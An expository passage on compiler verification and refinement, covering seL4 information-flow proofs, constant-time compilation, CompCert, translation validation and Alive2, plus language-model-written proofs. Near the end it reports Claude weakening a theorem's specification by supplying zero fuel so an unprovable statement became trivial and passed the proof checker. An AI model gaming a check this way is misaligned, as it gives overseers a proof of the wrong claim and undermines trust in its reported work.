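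Nonleakage survives refinement because it rules out specifications that leave open any choice whose outcome a user can see. The original specification left such choices open, and in several places the C code made them by reading kernel memory that the specification did not describe and that might have held another partition's secrets. The team rewrote the specification to define how the kernel makes each visible choice, then repaired the refinement proof. This work took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The information-flow proof took about 26, and Murray and colleagues estimate that proving the property directly on the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years.

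The work also exposed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last *capability* for it (a token that grants access) is deleted. A partition that deletes its own capability might learn whether another partition still has one. The team prevented this leak by requiring the initial setup to keep a spare copy of each such capability that no partition can access.

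The theorem depends on such setup conditions and assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C semantics, which addresses the assumption about the compiler. The theorem still does not cover timing, so information may leak between partitions that share a processor cache, for instance, through how long memory accesses take.

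Banning visible choices can also reject a secure design. Suppose a separate component writes the agent's replies and has no access to the fraud list. If the specification of the whole system allows either reply, it has a refinement in which the reply depends on the list, but these components could not implement that refinement. Murray and Lowe's *On Refinement−Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* shows that such conditions can raise false alarms, because some refinements of a whole system cannot be produced by refining its parts.

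### Stricter forms of refinement

Morgan's remedy keeps the free choices and tightens the definition of refinement. The semantics tracks the visible and hidden variables along with a *shadow*, the set of values the hidden variable could still have given everything the observer has seen. In the refund example, the shadow starts as {listed, unlisted}. A free choice between A and B leaves it unchanged, but the programmer's rule shrinks it to one value. A refinement must now leave the shadow at least as large as before, so the programmer's rule no longer qualifies.

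To keep the ordinary refinement laws, Morgan has to assume a more powerful observer, one who remembers every earlier value of the visible variable v. The program v := h; v := 0 copies a secret into v and then erases it, so someone who sees only the final value learns nothing. Suppose the next statement is v :∈ T, which may give v any value. The ordinary laws let a developer delete v := 0, because the next statement overwrites v, and then refine v :∈ T to a statement that leaves v unchanged. The result is v := h, which reveals the secret. A similar argument shows that the observer must also see which branch the program takes. Some programs that are safe against a weaker observer therefore fail the test. The method is still usable for small protocols, and Morgan applies it to one for oblivious transfer, a cryptographic exchange.

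Randomness can also cause problems, even when two systems have exactly the same traces. In the earlier example of a backward simulation, the specification fixes a request's outcome at the acknowledgement, while the agent decides only at the announcement. Suppose the shop tosses a coin between the two events to decide whether to audit the request. Under the specification, a dishonest insider who controls the open choices must commit before the toss, so the shop will audit about half of the wrongful payments. With the real agent, the insider can wait for the toss and cheat only when there is no audit.

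*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) addresses this problem for programs whose threads share data. It introduces *strong observational refinement*, a relation that preserves hyperproperties, including probabilistic ones. The relation applies to each *scheduler* separately, where a scheduler is a way of resolving open choices based on the events so far. *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (2024) uses a theorem by Attiya and Enea that this relation is equivalent to a form of forward simulation. A backward simulation alone is therefore not enough evidence to justify replacing a component that a randomized safeguard depends on.

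### Checking two copies together

A verifier can turn some hyperproperties into ordinary trace properties by running several copies of the system side by side, a construction called *self-composition*. For R3, the verifier takes two copies of the agent, gives them the same messages, and marks the customer as listed in only one. R3 then requires that the two replies never differ. This is a safety property of the pair, so the verifier can check it with the same tools as R1.

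A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if every violation can be shown by at most k finite beginnings of runs, and no further runs or events can undo the violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that for every k-safety hyperproperty, there is a safety property that k copies of the system satisfy exactly when the system satisfies the hyperproperty. The strict version of R3 is 2-safety, because two customers with the same message and different replies are enough to refute it. Refinement preserves this version of R3, because removing runs of the agent only removes pairs of runs.

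Checking pairs of states can take a lot of computation, because an agent with 1,000 states has up to 1,000,000 pairs. Self-composition also can't check every constraint. There is no fixed bound on the number of runs needed to refute "for any k, the system never outputs all k shares of a secret split into k." Generalized noninterference is violated when a required run doesn't exist, and no finite set of observed beginnings of runs can show that. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* extends self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties, including those Schneider had seen used for security.

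### Timing leaks from correct compilers

A compiler can also produce a program that computes the right answer but reveals a secret. Attackers can often recover a cryptographic key by measuring how long a program takes, so cryptographers write *constant-time* code, in which secrets must not affect which branches the program takes or which memory addresses it uses. Despite the name, the running time of this code may vary.

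Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) warn that tools that check this rule in source code miss leaks introduced by the compiler. They cite a report that Clang, when compiling for a 64-bit RISC-V processor, may introduce branches into cryptographic code generated by Fiat-Crypto.

CompCert has a correctness proof, but it could still add branches to a program. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of converting an unsigned 32-bit integer to a floating-point number. x86 has no instruction for this, so CompCert 3.4 tested whether the integer was below 2³¹ and handled the two cases separately. If the integer is secret, the branch reveals its highest bit. CompCert's correctness theorem still held, because the traces it compares record input and output but not branches.

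To fix this, Barthe and colleagues first added the result of every branch and the address of every memory access to the trace. They call this added information *leakage*. A program is constant-time if any two runs that differ only in their secret inputs have the same leakage. They also changed the compiler to use a conditional move, an instruction that selects one of two computed values without branching. They then proved that if a safe program in Clight, a large deterministic subset of C, is constant-time, the x86 code that the modified compiler produces is also constant-time.

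Trace inclusion can't prove this theorem, because the compiled program's leakage often differs from the source's. The theorem only requires that any change to the leakage not depend on secrets. Six of the 17 passes in the proof leave the leakage unchanged, so the old correctness arguments carry over. Five only remove some of it, for instance by replacing a memory access with a value already in a register, which is harmless as long as the decision to remove it doesn't depend on a secret. Another five transform the leakage, and only the remaining pass needed a full comparison of two source runs with two target runs.

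Programs built with the modified compiler run on average 1.45% slower than those built with the original. The theorem has gaps because two passes lack a security proof and the compiler does not support switch statements. Constant-time code offers less protection against attacks that exploit speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before it knows whether the work is needed.

Extending an existing proof takes far less work than writing a new one. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports that one person adapted the Bedrock2 compiler's correctness proof in 38 weeks, working 18 hours a week. Much of the project's time went into finding the right statement to prove.

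### Attacker code that the source language can't express

Compiler theorems often concern whole programs, but a real program usually runs together with other people's code. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. A source function takes a Boolean and always outputs 0. The target language has only numbers, so the compiler represents true as 0 and false as 1. The compiled function outputs 0 on those two inputs but 42 on any input of 3 or more. No caller written in the source language can pass such an input, so the source function satisfies "never output 42" whatever code calls it. An attacker who writes target code can pass a 3 and break that constraint.

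*Full abstraction*, the traditional standard for secure compilation, doesn't rule out this compiler. Its security requirement is that if no source code can tell two programs apart, no target code can tell their compiled versions apart. The faulty compiler adds the same bad behaviour to every function that takes a Boolean, so target code can't use that behaviour to tell two programs apart. A compiler can therefore be correct and preserve equivalences without preserving constraints.

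Abate and colleagues propose a more direct standard. A program *robustly* satisfies a constraint if it does so when linked with any other code, and a compiler has *robust preservation* for a class of constraints if compilation keeps every constraint in the class that the source program robustly satisfies. To prove it, one shows how to turn target attackers into source attackers with the same effect. How much a single source attacker has to explain depends on the class:

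| Constraints to preserve | What the source attacker must reproduce | Protection the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace properties | One trace of one program | Confine the attacker's code and stop it from changing the program's data |
| Hyperproperties | All traces of one program | Also hide the program's data |
| Relations between programs | All traces of every program | Also hide the program's code |

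The refund agent shows why secrecy is harder to preserve. Suppose target code can read the agent's private memory but can't change it. For any single run, a source attacker can guess the customer's fraud status and produce the same trace, so this access doesn't threaten R1. For R3, the same source attacker has to reproduce two runs, one with a listed customer and one with an unlisted customer, and a fixed guess is wrong in one of them.

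Hiding the code is harder still, and may require padding every compiled program to the same size and clearing leftover addresses that reveal the layout. An attacker who can measure time may defeat all these measures. Full abstraction usually needs this level of protection because it requires hiding the differences between programs. Even so, it can fail to preserve a simple safety rule.

Preserving all hyperproperties also requires the compiled program to have exactly the traces of the source, so the compiler can't even replace an unpredictable scheduler with a predictable one. Preserving only subset-closed hyperproperties allows such changes. Abate and colleagues proved that a translation between two very simple languages meets the strongest of their standards. *SECOMP* (2024) aims for a variant of robust preservation, limited to safety properties, for C programs divided into compartments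 that may not trust each other.

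## Compilers proved correct for every program

Barthe and colleagues could prove that their compiler keeps constant-time code constant-time because CompCert, the compiler they modified, already had a proof of ordinary correctness. That proof covers every program CompCert translates. A proof can cover infinitely many programs, which testing can't, if it goes through the translator's rules instead of the individual programs. The first proof of this kind is only a few pages long.

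### The proof of 1967

*Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (McCarthy and Painter, 1967) proves a compiler correct for expressions built from constants, variables and addition. McCarthy and Painter meant the proof as a prototype for harder proofs about usable compilers, and they hoped computers would eventually check those proofs. Their target machine did its arithmetic in one special register, the accumulator, and kept other values in numbered registers. *The formal verification of compilers* (Leroy, 2017) teaches the same argument with a stack machine, which shortens the proof. A stack is a list of numbers that a program can extend or shorten only at the top.

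For addition, the machine needs three instructions: *push n* puts the number n on top of the stack, *load x* puts the current value of the variable x there, and *add* replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The compiler has one rule for each kind of expression:

| Expression | Code |
|---|---|
| a constant n | push n |
| a variable x | load x |
| a sum a + b | code for a; code for b; add |

For `x + 3`, these rules give `load x; push 3; add`. If x is 5 and the stack starts empty, it holds [5], then [3, 5], then [8], with the top written first.

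The theorem is that for every expression e, all values of the variables and every starting stack, the code for e ends with the value of e on top of the starting stack, which is otherwise unchanged. The proof is an induction on the structure of the expression:

- **Constants.** The code is push n, which puts n on top, and n is the value of the expression.
- **Variables.** The code is load x, which puts the value of x on top.
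- **Sums.** Assume the theorem for a and for b. The code for a puts the value of a on the starting stack. The code for b then starts from this longer stack and puts the value of b on top of it. The instruction add replaces the two numbers with their sum, which is the value of a + b.

Every expression is a constant, a variable or a sum of smaller expressions, so the theorem holds for all of them.

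The theorem has to cover every starting stack, although users only care about programs that start with an empty one. The code for b starts with the value of a already on the stack, so a theorem about empty stacks would not apply to it. People who prove compilers correct often have to find a more general statement than the one they want before the induction works.

McCarthy and Painter's theorem has a similar generalisation. Their compiler takes a number t and may use only registers from t upwards for temporary storage. For a + b, the code computes a, stores the result in register t, computes b using registers from t + 1 upwards, and adds register t. If the compiler passed t instead of t + 1 when translating b, it would still translate x + 3 correctly, because a constant needs no temporary storage. But for x + (y + 2), with x = 5 and y = 1, the code would return 4 instead of 8, because the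 inner sum would overwrite the stored 5. The induction fails for this compiler because nothing guarantees that register t still holds the value of a after the code computes b.

McCarthy and Painter assumed that the plus sign means the same operation in the source and target languages. This is a substantial assumption for a real compiler, because processors add fixed-width numbers and sums too large to fit wrap around.

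In *Compiling a 50-Year Journey*, Hutton and Bahr (2017) calculate the compiler from the correctness equation, much as Morgan and colleagues derived their square root program. Whenever the calculation gets stuck, they introduce a machine instruction that lets it continue. This produces essentially McCarthy and Painter's compiler, along with the instructions of its target machine.

### What CompCert's theorem covers

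Leroy and others developed CompCert for critical embedded software, such as programs that control aircraft. It accepts almost all of C and produces code for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors. Its theorem, as given in the CompCert manual, is that if the compiler turns a source program S into assembly code T without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of T is one that the semantics of C allows for S, or an improvement on one.

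A program's *observable behaviour* is its trace, together with whether it stops normally, stops with an error or runs forever. The trace records the program's input, output and accesses to volatile variables, which C programs use to communicate with hardware. Running time and memory use are not included, so the theorem doesn't rule out the timing leaks described earlier or the compiled program running out of memory.

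The word "improvement" is there because of *undefined behaviour*. The C standard places no requirements on what a program does if it divides by zero, reads outside an array or makes one of many similar errors. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds in the 1999 version of the standard. Compilers use this freedom to make programs faster. If a program computes x := 1 / y and then immediately x := 42, a compiler may delete the division, even though the original would have failed when y is 0.

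This freedom can remove a safety constraint. Yang and colleagues describe a case from the developers of Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted programs in a sandbox. A routine rewrite made some code shift 1 left by 32 places on a platform with 32-bit integers, an operation whose result is undefined. The compiler used this to turn one of the sandbox's safety checks into an instruction that does nothing. A correctness theorem that exempts undefined behaviour permits such a translation.

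CompCert's exemption is narrower than the standard's. If S behaves properly and then does something undefined, T must produce the same trace up to that point and may do anything afterwards. Leroy's example is a program that prints "dividing by zero" and then divides by zero. The C standard lets a compiler move the division before the message, so that the message never appears. CompCert's theorem guarantees that it does appear. CompCert's semantics also defines some operations that the standard leaves undefined, such as signed integer additions that overflow.

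Suppose someone writes the refund agent's payment software in C, and the program reads outside an array after paying a customer $40. The theorem guarantees the $40 payment, but the machine code may then pay $150 without approval, and CompCert would still be correct. The developers therefore have to show that the source program has no undefined behavior.

Once they have shown this, constraints carry over from source to machine code. S then has no undefined behaviour for the compiler to improve, so T's behaviour is one that S allows. T therefore satisfies every trace property that S satisfies, by the same inclusion argument as for any sound translation. This covers both R1 and R2 if payments, approvals and answers are observable events.

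In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) compares this theorem with a stricter and a looser alternative. The stricter one requires S and T to have the same behaviours. No ordinary C compiler satisfies it, because C often leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. Suppose x starts at 0, f adds 1 to x, g subtracts 1 from x, and each returns the new value of x. Then f() + g() is 1 if f runs first and −1 if g does. The compiler picks one order, so T has fewer behaviours than S.

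The looser alternative requires only that T meet the specification that S meets. If the specification is "print a prime number", a compiler can turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11. This gives the compiler more freedom, but changing the specification may require a new proof about the compiler. CompCert's theorem avoids this because it covers every specification.

The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejects every program would also count as verified, just as the refund agent that pays nobody complies with R1. Testing is needed to find out whether CompCert accepts the programs people need. In a comment on the blog post *Trust, But Verify*, one of CompCert's developers recalls that random tests of versions 2.0 and 2.1 found missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error. These failures were inconvenient but didn't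 contradict the theorem.

### Why the proof starts from the source

The theorem requires that S allow everything T does. A direct proof would match each step of the machine code to steps in the source program. Leroy's lectures show why this is hard. The source language evaluates `1 + 2` in one step, but the stack machine needs `push 1; push 2; add`. After the first instruction, the remaining code is `push 2; add`, which is not the compiled form of any expression, so no source state corresponds to it.

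Leroy therefore works in the other direction and shows that T can match every step of S with one or more instructions. The proof can then follow the source program's execution, using the compiler's rules to find the matching instructions. But this proves only completeness, meaning that T has every behaviour of S. T might also have behaviours that S forbids, and the theorem requires soundness, which rules them out.

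This gap disappears when T is deterministic. Suppose that T has exactly one behaviour and S has at least one. Since T has every behaviour of S, both must have the same single behaviour. Single-threaded machine code is deterministic apart from its inputs, so the condition on T is easy to prove.

Leroy calls a proof a *forward simulation* if it matches source steps with target steps, and a *backward simulation* if it matches target steps with source steps. In refinement, a forward simulation starts from the concrete system, so it runs in the opposite direction to Leroy's.

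Input complicates the argument because its values come from outside the program, so even machine code can have several behaviours. Early versions of CompCert avoided the problem by assuming that earlier outputs completely determine each input. Later versions use a theorem by Ševčík and colleagues that doesn't need this assumption. The theorem requires that the target program's behaviour vary only with the input values it receives, and that the source program be able to continue with any value it might receive.

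The proof needs an extra condition for programs that run forever. Some source steps, such as moving on to the next statement, produce no machine instruction, so the proof must let T match a step by doing nothing. Suppose a faulty compiler translates "while true, do nothing" into no code at all. T can then match every step of the endless loop by doing nothing, even though T goes on to the next statement and S never does. To exclude this, the proof assigns a whole number to each source state and shows that the number falls whenever T does nothing. Like the variant in the refinement calculus's loop law, this number cannot keep falling forever, so T must eventually execute an instruction.

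### Putting the passes together

CompCert translates C to assembly in 15 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each language has its own formal semantics, and each pass has its own proof. The proofs compose because semantic preservation, like refinement, is transitive.

CompCert's developers have to prove one step by backward simulation, which is harder than forward simulation. That step fixes the order of evaluation, which removes behaviours, so its result can't match everything the source might do. The backward simulation relates C with many possible orders to C with one fixed order. Forward simulations then lead from the fixed-order version to assembly. The developers combine these into a single forward simulation, use determinism to convert it into a backward one, and compose it with the first proof.

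Register allocation shows what one of these proofs involves. Before this pass, a program can use any number of temporary variables. The pass assigns each variable a place in one of the processor's few registers or in memory, and several variables may share a place. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy relates the states of the two programs by requiring a variable to have the same value as its assigned place only when the program may still use that value. The proof can't require this of every variable at all times, because two variables that share a place usually have different values. With this weaker requirement, the proof becomes a routine check of each kind of instruction, and the conditions it needs are exactly the textbook rules for deciding which variables may share a place.

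### Cost and evidence

In 2009, CompCert consisted of 42,000 lines written for the Rocq proof assistant (then called Coq) and had taken about three person-years. The compilation algorithms made up 14% of those lines, the semantics of the languages 10%, and the correctness proof 76%. By 2017, Leroy put the proof at 120,000 lines and eight person-years. According to the manual, programs compiled with CompCert for 64-bit ARM processors run at about 90% of the speed of programs compiled with the widely used compiler GCC at its first optimisation level.

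Yang and colleagues ran the best independent test of this work. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If one compiler's executable gave a different output from the majority, that compiler had probably mistranslated the program.

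Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the system behind Clang. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. For example, the version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

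CompCert also had six bugs that produced wrong code, but these were in the front end, which prepares a program for the verified passes and had no proof at the time. In one of them, CompCert compiled a comparison of −1 with a number that is always 0 or 1 as if −1 were a large positive number. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to such conversions.

Two other bugs came from the formal semantics of PowerPC assembly. Some PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a memory offset, but the semantics omitted this limit, so the verified compiler could produce offsets that didn't fit. The assembler, the program that turns assembly text into machine code, rejected them. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

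Tests with Csmith found no errors in CompCert's middle end, which contains the optimisations and is where Csmith found many of the bugs in other compilers. After about six years of processor time, the tests had found no wrong-code errors in the development version of early 2011. This is strong evidence that the proof removed a real class of errors, since the same tests found such errors in every other compiler tested. The evidence is weaker for features that Csmith did not generate, including floating-point numbers, recursion and function pointers.

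### The trusted base

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, uses a division of the trusted base into formal models, system components without a model, and tools that check proofs. CompCert's trusted base fits these groups fairly well:

| Group | What CompCert's users have to trust |
|---|---|
| Formal models | The semantics of C and of each processor's assembly language |
| Components outside the proof | The preprocessor; type-checking and early simplifications; the code that expands some pseudo-instructions, such as those for memory copying; the assembler and linker; agreement with separately compiled libraries on how functions call each other |
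| Proof and build tools | Rocq's logic and proof checker; the mechanism that extracts an executable compiler from the Rocq source; the OCaml compiler and runtime system that build and run it |

The items about libraries and pseudo-instructions come from the list in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination and Loop-Invariant Code Motion* (2021), which describes two added optimisations. According to the manual's estimate, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. The processor must also match its model.

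Leroy worries least about the proof assistant, because a small checker re-examines every proof. He worries most about the semantics. An expert can review the semantics, which is much shorter than the compiler, and run example programs through an executable version of it. Another approach is to prove that it agrees with an independently written semantics. None of these methods proves that the semantics matches the language standard, which is written in English.

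Some components are outside the proof because nobody has a mathematical specification for them. The manual gives preprocessing as a typical case, where one can't even state a correctness theorem. Leroy saw a similar difficulty with parsing, which turns program text into a structured object. The meaning of the text is normally defined as the meaning of that object, so the text has no independent meaning to compare with the object's. CompCert's parser now has a proof, but the difficulty is more severe when the source is an English policy.

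CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the programming language ML, has a smaller trusted base. Its correctness theorem covers the bytes of machine code, so users need not trust an assembler to encode the instructions. Its developers also ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4. This produced a verified machine-code version of the compiler without an unverified extraction step or a separate ML compiler. Users still have to trust the models of ML and the processor, the proof assistant, and some code that connects programs to the operating system.

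### Compiler proofs written by language models

Writing such proofs has become much less laborious in 2026. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to prove one pass of the CertiCoq compiler correct. CertiCoq translates programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. The pass names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes "let r be g(x), then compute f(r)".

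Human experts had spent several months on a proof of about 5,300 lines for a closely related pass. Paraskevopoulou told Claude to use that proof as a template. In about 96 hours, Claude produced a proof of about 7,800 lines, which Rocq checked. Claude had earlier tried to finish a partial proof that a person had abandoned, but that attempt stalled.

The theorem covers programs that terminate. If the source program ends with a value, the translated program ends with a corresponding value. When the result is a data structure, the two structures must match piece by piece. When the result is a function, any function counts as corresponding under the whole-program version of the theorem, so the theorem doesn't constrain what the translated function does when it is called later.

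The theorem does not rule out a translation that makes an endless program stop. The template handled this case by giving each run a limited number of steps, called *fuel*, and showing that whenever the source runs out of a given amount, the target also runs out of some amount at least as large. Claude found that this fails for the new pass, because applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source but only two after translation. CakeML avoids this problem by adding "tick" instructions that use up fuel and do nothing else.

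Paraskevopoulou chose the proof technique, divided the work into stages, decided which case Claude should tackle next, and occasionally explained an argument in ordinary language. Claude's first version of the main theorem was not general enough for the induction because it did not allow for arbitrary code after the translated fragment, an omission like stating the 1967 theorem only for empty stacks. Claude fixed this after Paraskevopoulou pointed it out. Near the end, Paraskevopoulou also corrected two proof commands by hand. Nobody recorded the human hours, and the earlier proof required experts to invent the technique, so 96 hours and "several months" are not directly comparable.

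The most worrying event was a change to the specification. When Claude could not prove the statement about programs that run forever, it removed the condition on the amount of fuel and supplied zero. With no fuel, every program runs out immediately, so the requirement became trivial. Rocq accepted the proof because it checks only whether a proof establishes the stated theorem, not whether that theorem is the one people wanted. The change was discovered only during work on the final theorem, so people still have to read the statements even when they leave the proofs to a machine.

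In the April 2026 blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, Paraskevopoulou reports using language models to extend the proof to programs that never terminate and to a richer source language. The work was still somewhat frustrating, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was considerably more effective at it than Claude.

By November, one expert directing many agents in parallel had moved CompCert's verified core from Rocq to the proof assistant Lean in about six weeks, as *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes. The Lean version covers the path from C to x86-64 assembly and includes proofs of all 4,908 recorded obligations, with no special axioms added. The agents had the original definitions and proofs to work from, so the six weeks are not comparable with the eight person-years that CompCert had taken by 2017.

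Moving the definitions to Lean was itself a translation of a specification, so an agent that slightly changed the semantics of C could have produced a valid proof about the wrong language. The workflow therefore included an audit of the translated definitions and theorem statements before the agents rebuilt most of the proofs.

The agents then improved the compiler while keeping its theorem. After 24 hours of active work, GPT-6-astra produced a Lean version whose compiled programs ran 11.7% faster than those of the original CompCert on 29 small tests. With the same budget, its Rocq version gained 2.3%. An agent can try many optimisations here because the proof checker rejects any change that breaks the theorem.

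### What a theorem about every program requires

The proof for x + 3 used a definition of an expression's value, a definition of what each machine instruction does, and three fixed compilation rules, each with its own case in the induction. CompCert needs larger versions of the same things: a formal semantics for the source language, another for the target language, and a translation algorithm that stays the same from run to run.

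When a shop asks a language model to turn its refund policy into formulas, the formulas have a formal semantics but the English policy does not. Nobody can list the model's translation rules and prove each one correct, and the same request can produce different translations, as it did for Dai and colleagues. The shop can still check each formula after the model writes it.

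## Checking each translation after it is made

A proof like CompCert's covers one version of a compiler, and any change to the compiler means redoing part of the proof. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman argued in *Translation Validation* (1998) that this discourages developers from improving their compilers. They proposed checking each run of the compiler instead. In *translation validation*, a separate program called a validator tries to prove after each run that the output correctly implements the input.

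One validator has two parts. An analyzer searches for a proof that the original and translated programs match, and a much simpler checker confirms the proof, so users mainly have to trust the checker. If the programs don't match, the analyzer produces a counterexample, a scenario in which they behave differently.

### What each approach guarantees

Leroy compares this approach with others by stating what each one guarantees. Let S be a source program, C the compiled code, and S ≈ C the claim that C preserves the meaning of S.

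| Approach | Guarantee | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | For all S and C: Comp(S) = C ⇒ S ≈ C | The compiler reports an error and produces no code |
| Unverified validator | If Validate(S, C) = true, then S ≈ C, provided the validator has no relevant bug | The user discards C or studies the counterexample |
| Verified validator | For all S and C: Validate(S, C) = true ⇒ S ≈ C | The user discards C, which may still be correct |
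| Certifying compiler | CComp(S) = (C, π), where π is a proof that C satisfies Spec | The compiler finds no proof, or the recipient's checker rejects π and the recipient doesn't run C |

Unlike the others, a *certifying compiler* usually produces a proof of a general property of its output, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't. The recipient can check that proof without seeing the source, but a memory-safe program can still compute the wrong answer.

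An unverified compiler and a verified validator together make a verified compiler. It outputs the compiled code if the validator returns true and reports an error otherwise. Any code it outputs has passed the validator, so S ≈ C. This saves work when a result is simpler to check than to produce. Leroy describes two optimizations for CompCert that use the method, one of which reorders machine instructions.

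Whether two programs have the same meaning is undecidable in general, so a verified validator has to reject some correct translations.

### How a validator works

Suppose a compiler replaces a multiplication inside a loop with a running addition:

```
source                      target
i := 0; s := 0              i := 0; t := 0; k := 0
while i < n:                while i < n:
    s := s + 4 * i              t := t + k; k := k + 4
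    i := i + 1                  i := i + 1
return s                    return t
```

The validator can't run both programs for every n, so it builds a proof by induction.

1. It pairs points in the two programs where their states should correspond. Here these are the tops of the two loops and the two return statements.
2. It guesses an invariant that relates the states at the top of the loops: i and n are the same in both programs, s = t, and k = 4 × i.
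3. It generates the conditions that make the guess an induction. The invariant must hold on first arrival, which it does because all the variables involved except n start at 0. If it holds at the start of a pass, both programs must make the same choice about continuing, and it must hold again after the pass. This requires s + 4 × i = t + k and k + 4 = 4 × (i + 1). When the loops end, s must equal t.
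4. It sends the negation of each condition to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the condition always holds.

Choosing where to compare the two programs can be the hardest part when their languages work differently. SIGNAL is a control-system language in which all the equations of a step hold at once. Pnueli and colleagues translated it into C, which executes one statement at a time. Halfway through a step, the C variables match no state of the SIGNAL program, so the validator compares the states at one point near the end of each pass through the C code.

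The guess can come from an untrusted source, because the solver still has to prove every condition before the validator accepts a translation. Some compilers supply hints to help make the guess. A bad guess can still make the validator reject a correct translation. Without k = 4 × i in the invariant, for example, the solver would find i = 1 and k = 7, which break the third step, even though the programs never reach that state.

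### An optimization that depends on undefined overflow

The same rewrite can be correct under one semantics and wrong under another. Suppose a compiler replaces x + 1 > x with *true*, where x is a signed 8-bit integer (−128 to 127). If integers wrap around, 127 + 1 is −128, so the original comparison is false for x = 127. A solver searching for an x with x + 1 ≤ x would find this value, and the validator would reject the rewrite.

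If overflow is undefined, as it is for signed integers in C, the source program allows any result for x = 127. The validator then excludes that value from the search, the solver finds no other counterexample, and the rewrite passes. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that their LLVM validator checks refinement rather than equivalence because compilers often change a program's meaning in permitted ways.

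In the intermediate language LLVM uses to represent programs, an addition can carry a flag that makes overflow produce *poison*, a marker for an unusable result that an optimization may replace with any value. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes an optimization that mishandled this flag when it changed ((a + b) + c) + d into (a + c) + (b + d) so that the processor could do two additions at once. With 8-bit values a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, the original computes 0, then 100, then 0, without overflow. The optimized version computes 100 + 100, which doesn't fit in 8 bits, so its result is poison. The fix was to remove the flag from the new additions, so that a + c and b + d wrap around to −56 and 56, which add up to 0.

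### Alive2

Alive2 takes an LLVM function before and after an optimization. For every input I and output O, it checks that

the target can return O on I ⇒ the source can return some O′ on I that O refines.

In simple cases, O refines O′ if they are equal or O′ is poison. Alive2 first checks that its assumptions about the inputs don't contradict each other, since contradictory assumptions would make the implication trivially true. It handles a loop by copying the body a fixed number of times and ignoring runs that need more iterations, so it can miss a bug that appears only in a longer run. Some optimizations combine 32 iterations into one, and checking them may take 64 copies.

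Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's tests. It flagged 121 violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that fail by design when an outside tool runs. The team reported 47 new LLVM bugs, 28 of which had fixes by publication.

Some of the bugs came from the English document that defines LLVM's language. The document was vague about how the instruction that selects one of two values should treat poison. The instruction had at least five possible meanings, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones, which led to wrong code in real programs. The developers had to agree on one meaning before anyone could tell which optimizations were wrong. The project contributed eight changes to the document.

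Real applications were much harder to check than short tests. The team compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, with a limit of one minute for each run of the solver. The optimizations produced about 24,400 changed versions of functions:

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct within the loop bound | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Solver ran out of time | 5,472 | 22% |
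| Solver ran out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| Function used an unsupported feature | 12,840 | 53% |

Raising the time limit to five minutes increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

Alive2 can also miss bugs in functions it checks. In a random sample of 36 bugs reported by other people, it found 29. It missed five because it assumed a function call never changes certain local variables, one because a loop needed about 65,000 passes, and one because a loop never ended. Users also have to trust Alive2's 23,000 lines of C++, LLVM's parser and the solver Z3. The team found six bugs in Z3 that could produce wrong answers.

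Alive2 still checks only one function at a time. It does not support optimizations that work across functions and may report false counterexamples for them, according to a copy of its documentation that Ecosyste.ms stored in May 2026.

### Matching the seL4 kernel's binary to its source

The seL4 proofs described earlier concern C code, but a computer runs the compiled kernel. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), connected the two by matching about 9,500 lines of C to the 11,736 machine instructions that an ordinary version of the GCC compiler produced.

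An earlier attempt used CompCert, but its formal interpretation of C might differ from the one in the seL4 proofs, especially where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard. The later method starts from the exact formal text that the seL4 proofs use. For the compiled code, a decompiler turns each piece of machine code into a mathematical function and proves that this function agrees with a detailed model of the ARM processor. For example, if a C function returns (i + j) / 2, the decompiler extracts a function that adds two registers and shifts the result right by one bit.

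The tools then convert both versions into the same simple graph language and compare them function by function, using paired points, invariants and two SMT solvers. The comparison can assume that the C code is free of errors such as following an invalid pointer, because the earlier proofs already established this.

The method avoids one weakness of a verified compiler, which may be based on a misreading of the C standard. Sewell and colleagues need only show that GCC's output agrees with the formal text used in the kernel proofs. If the text and GCC depart from the standard in the same way, the properties proved about the kernel still hold for the binary.

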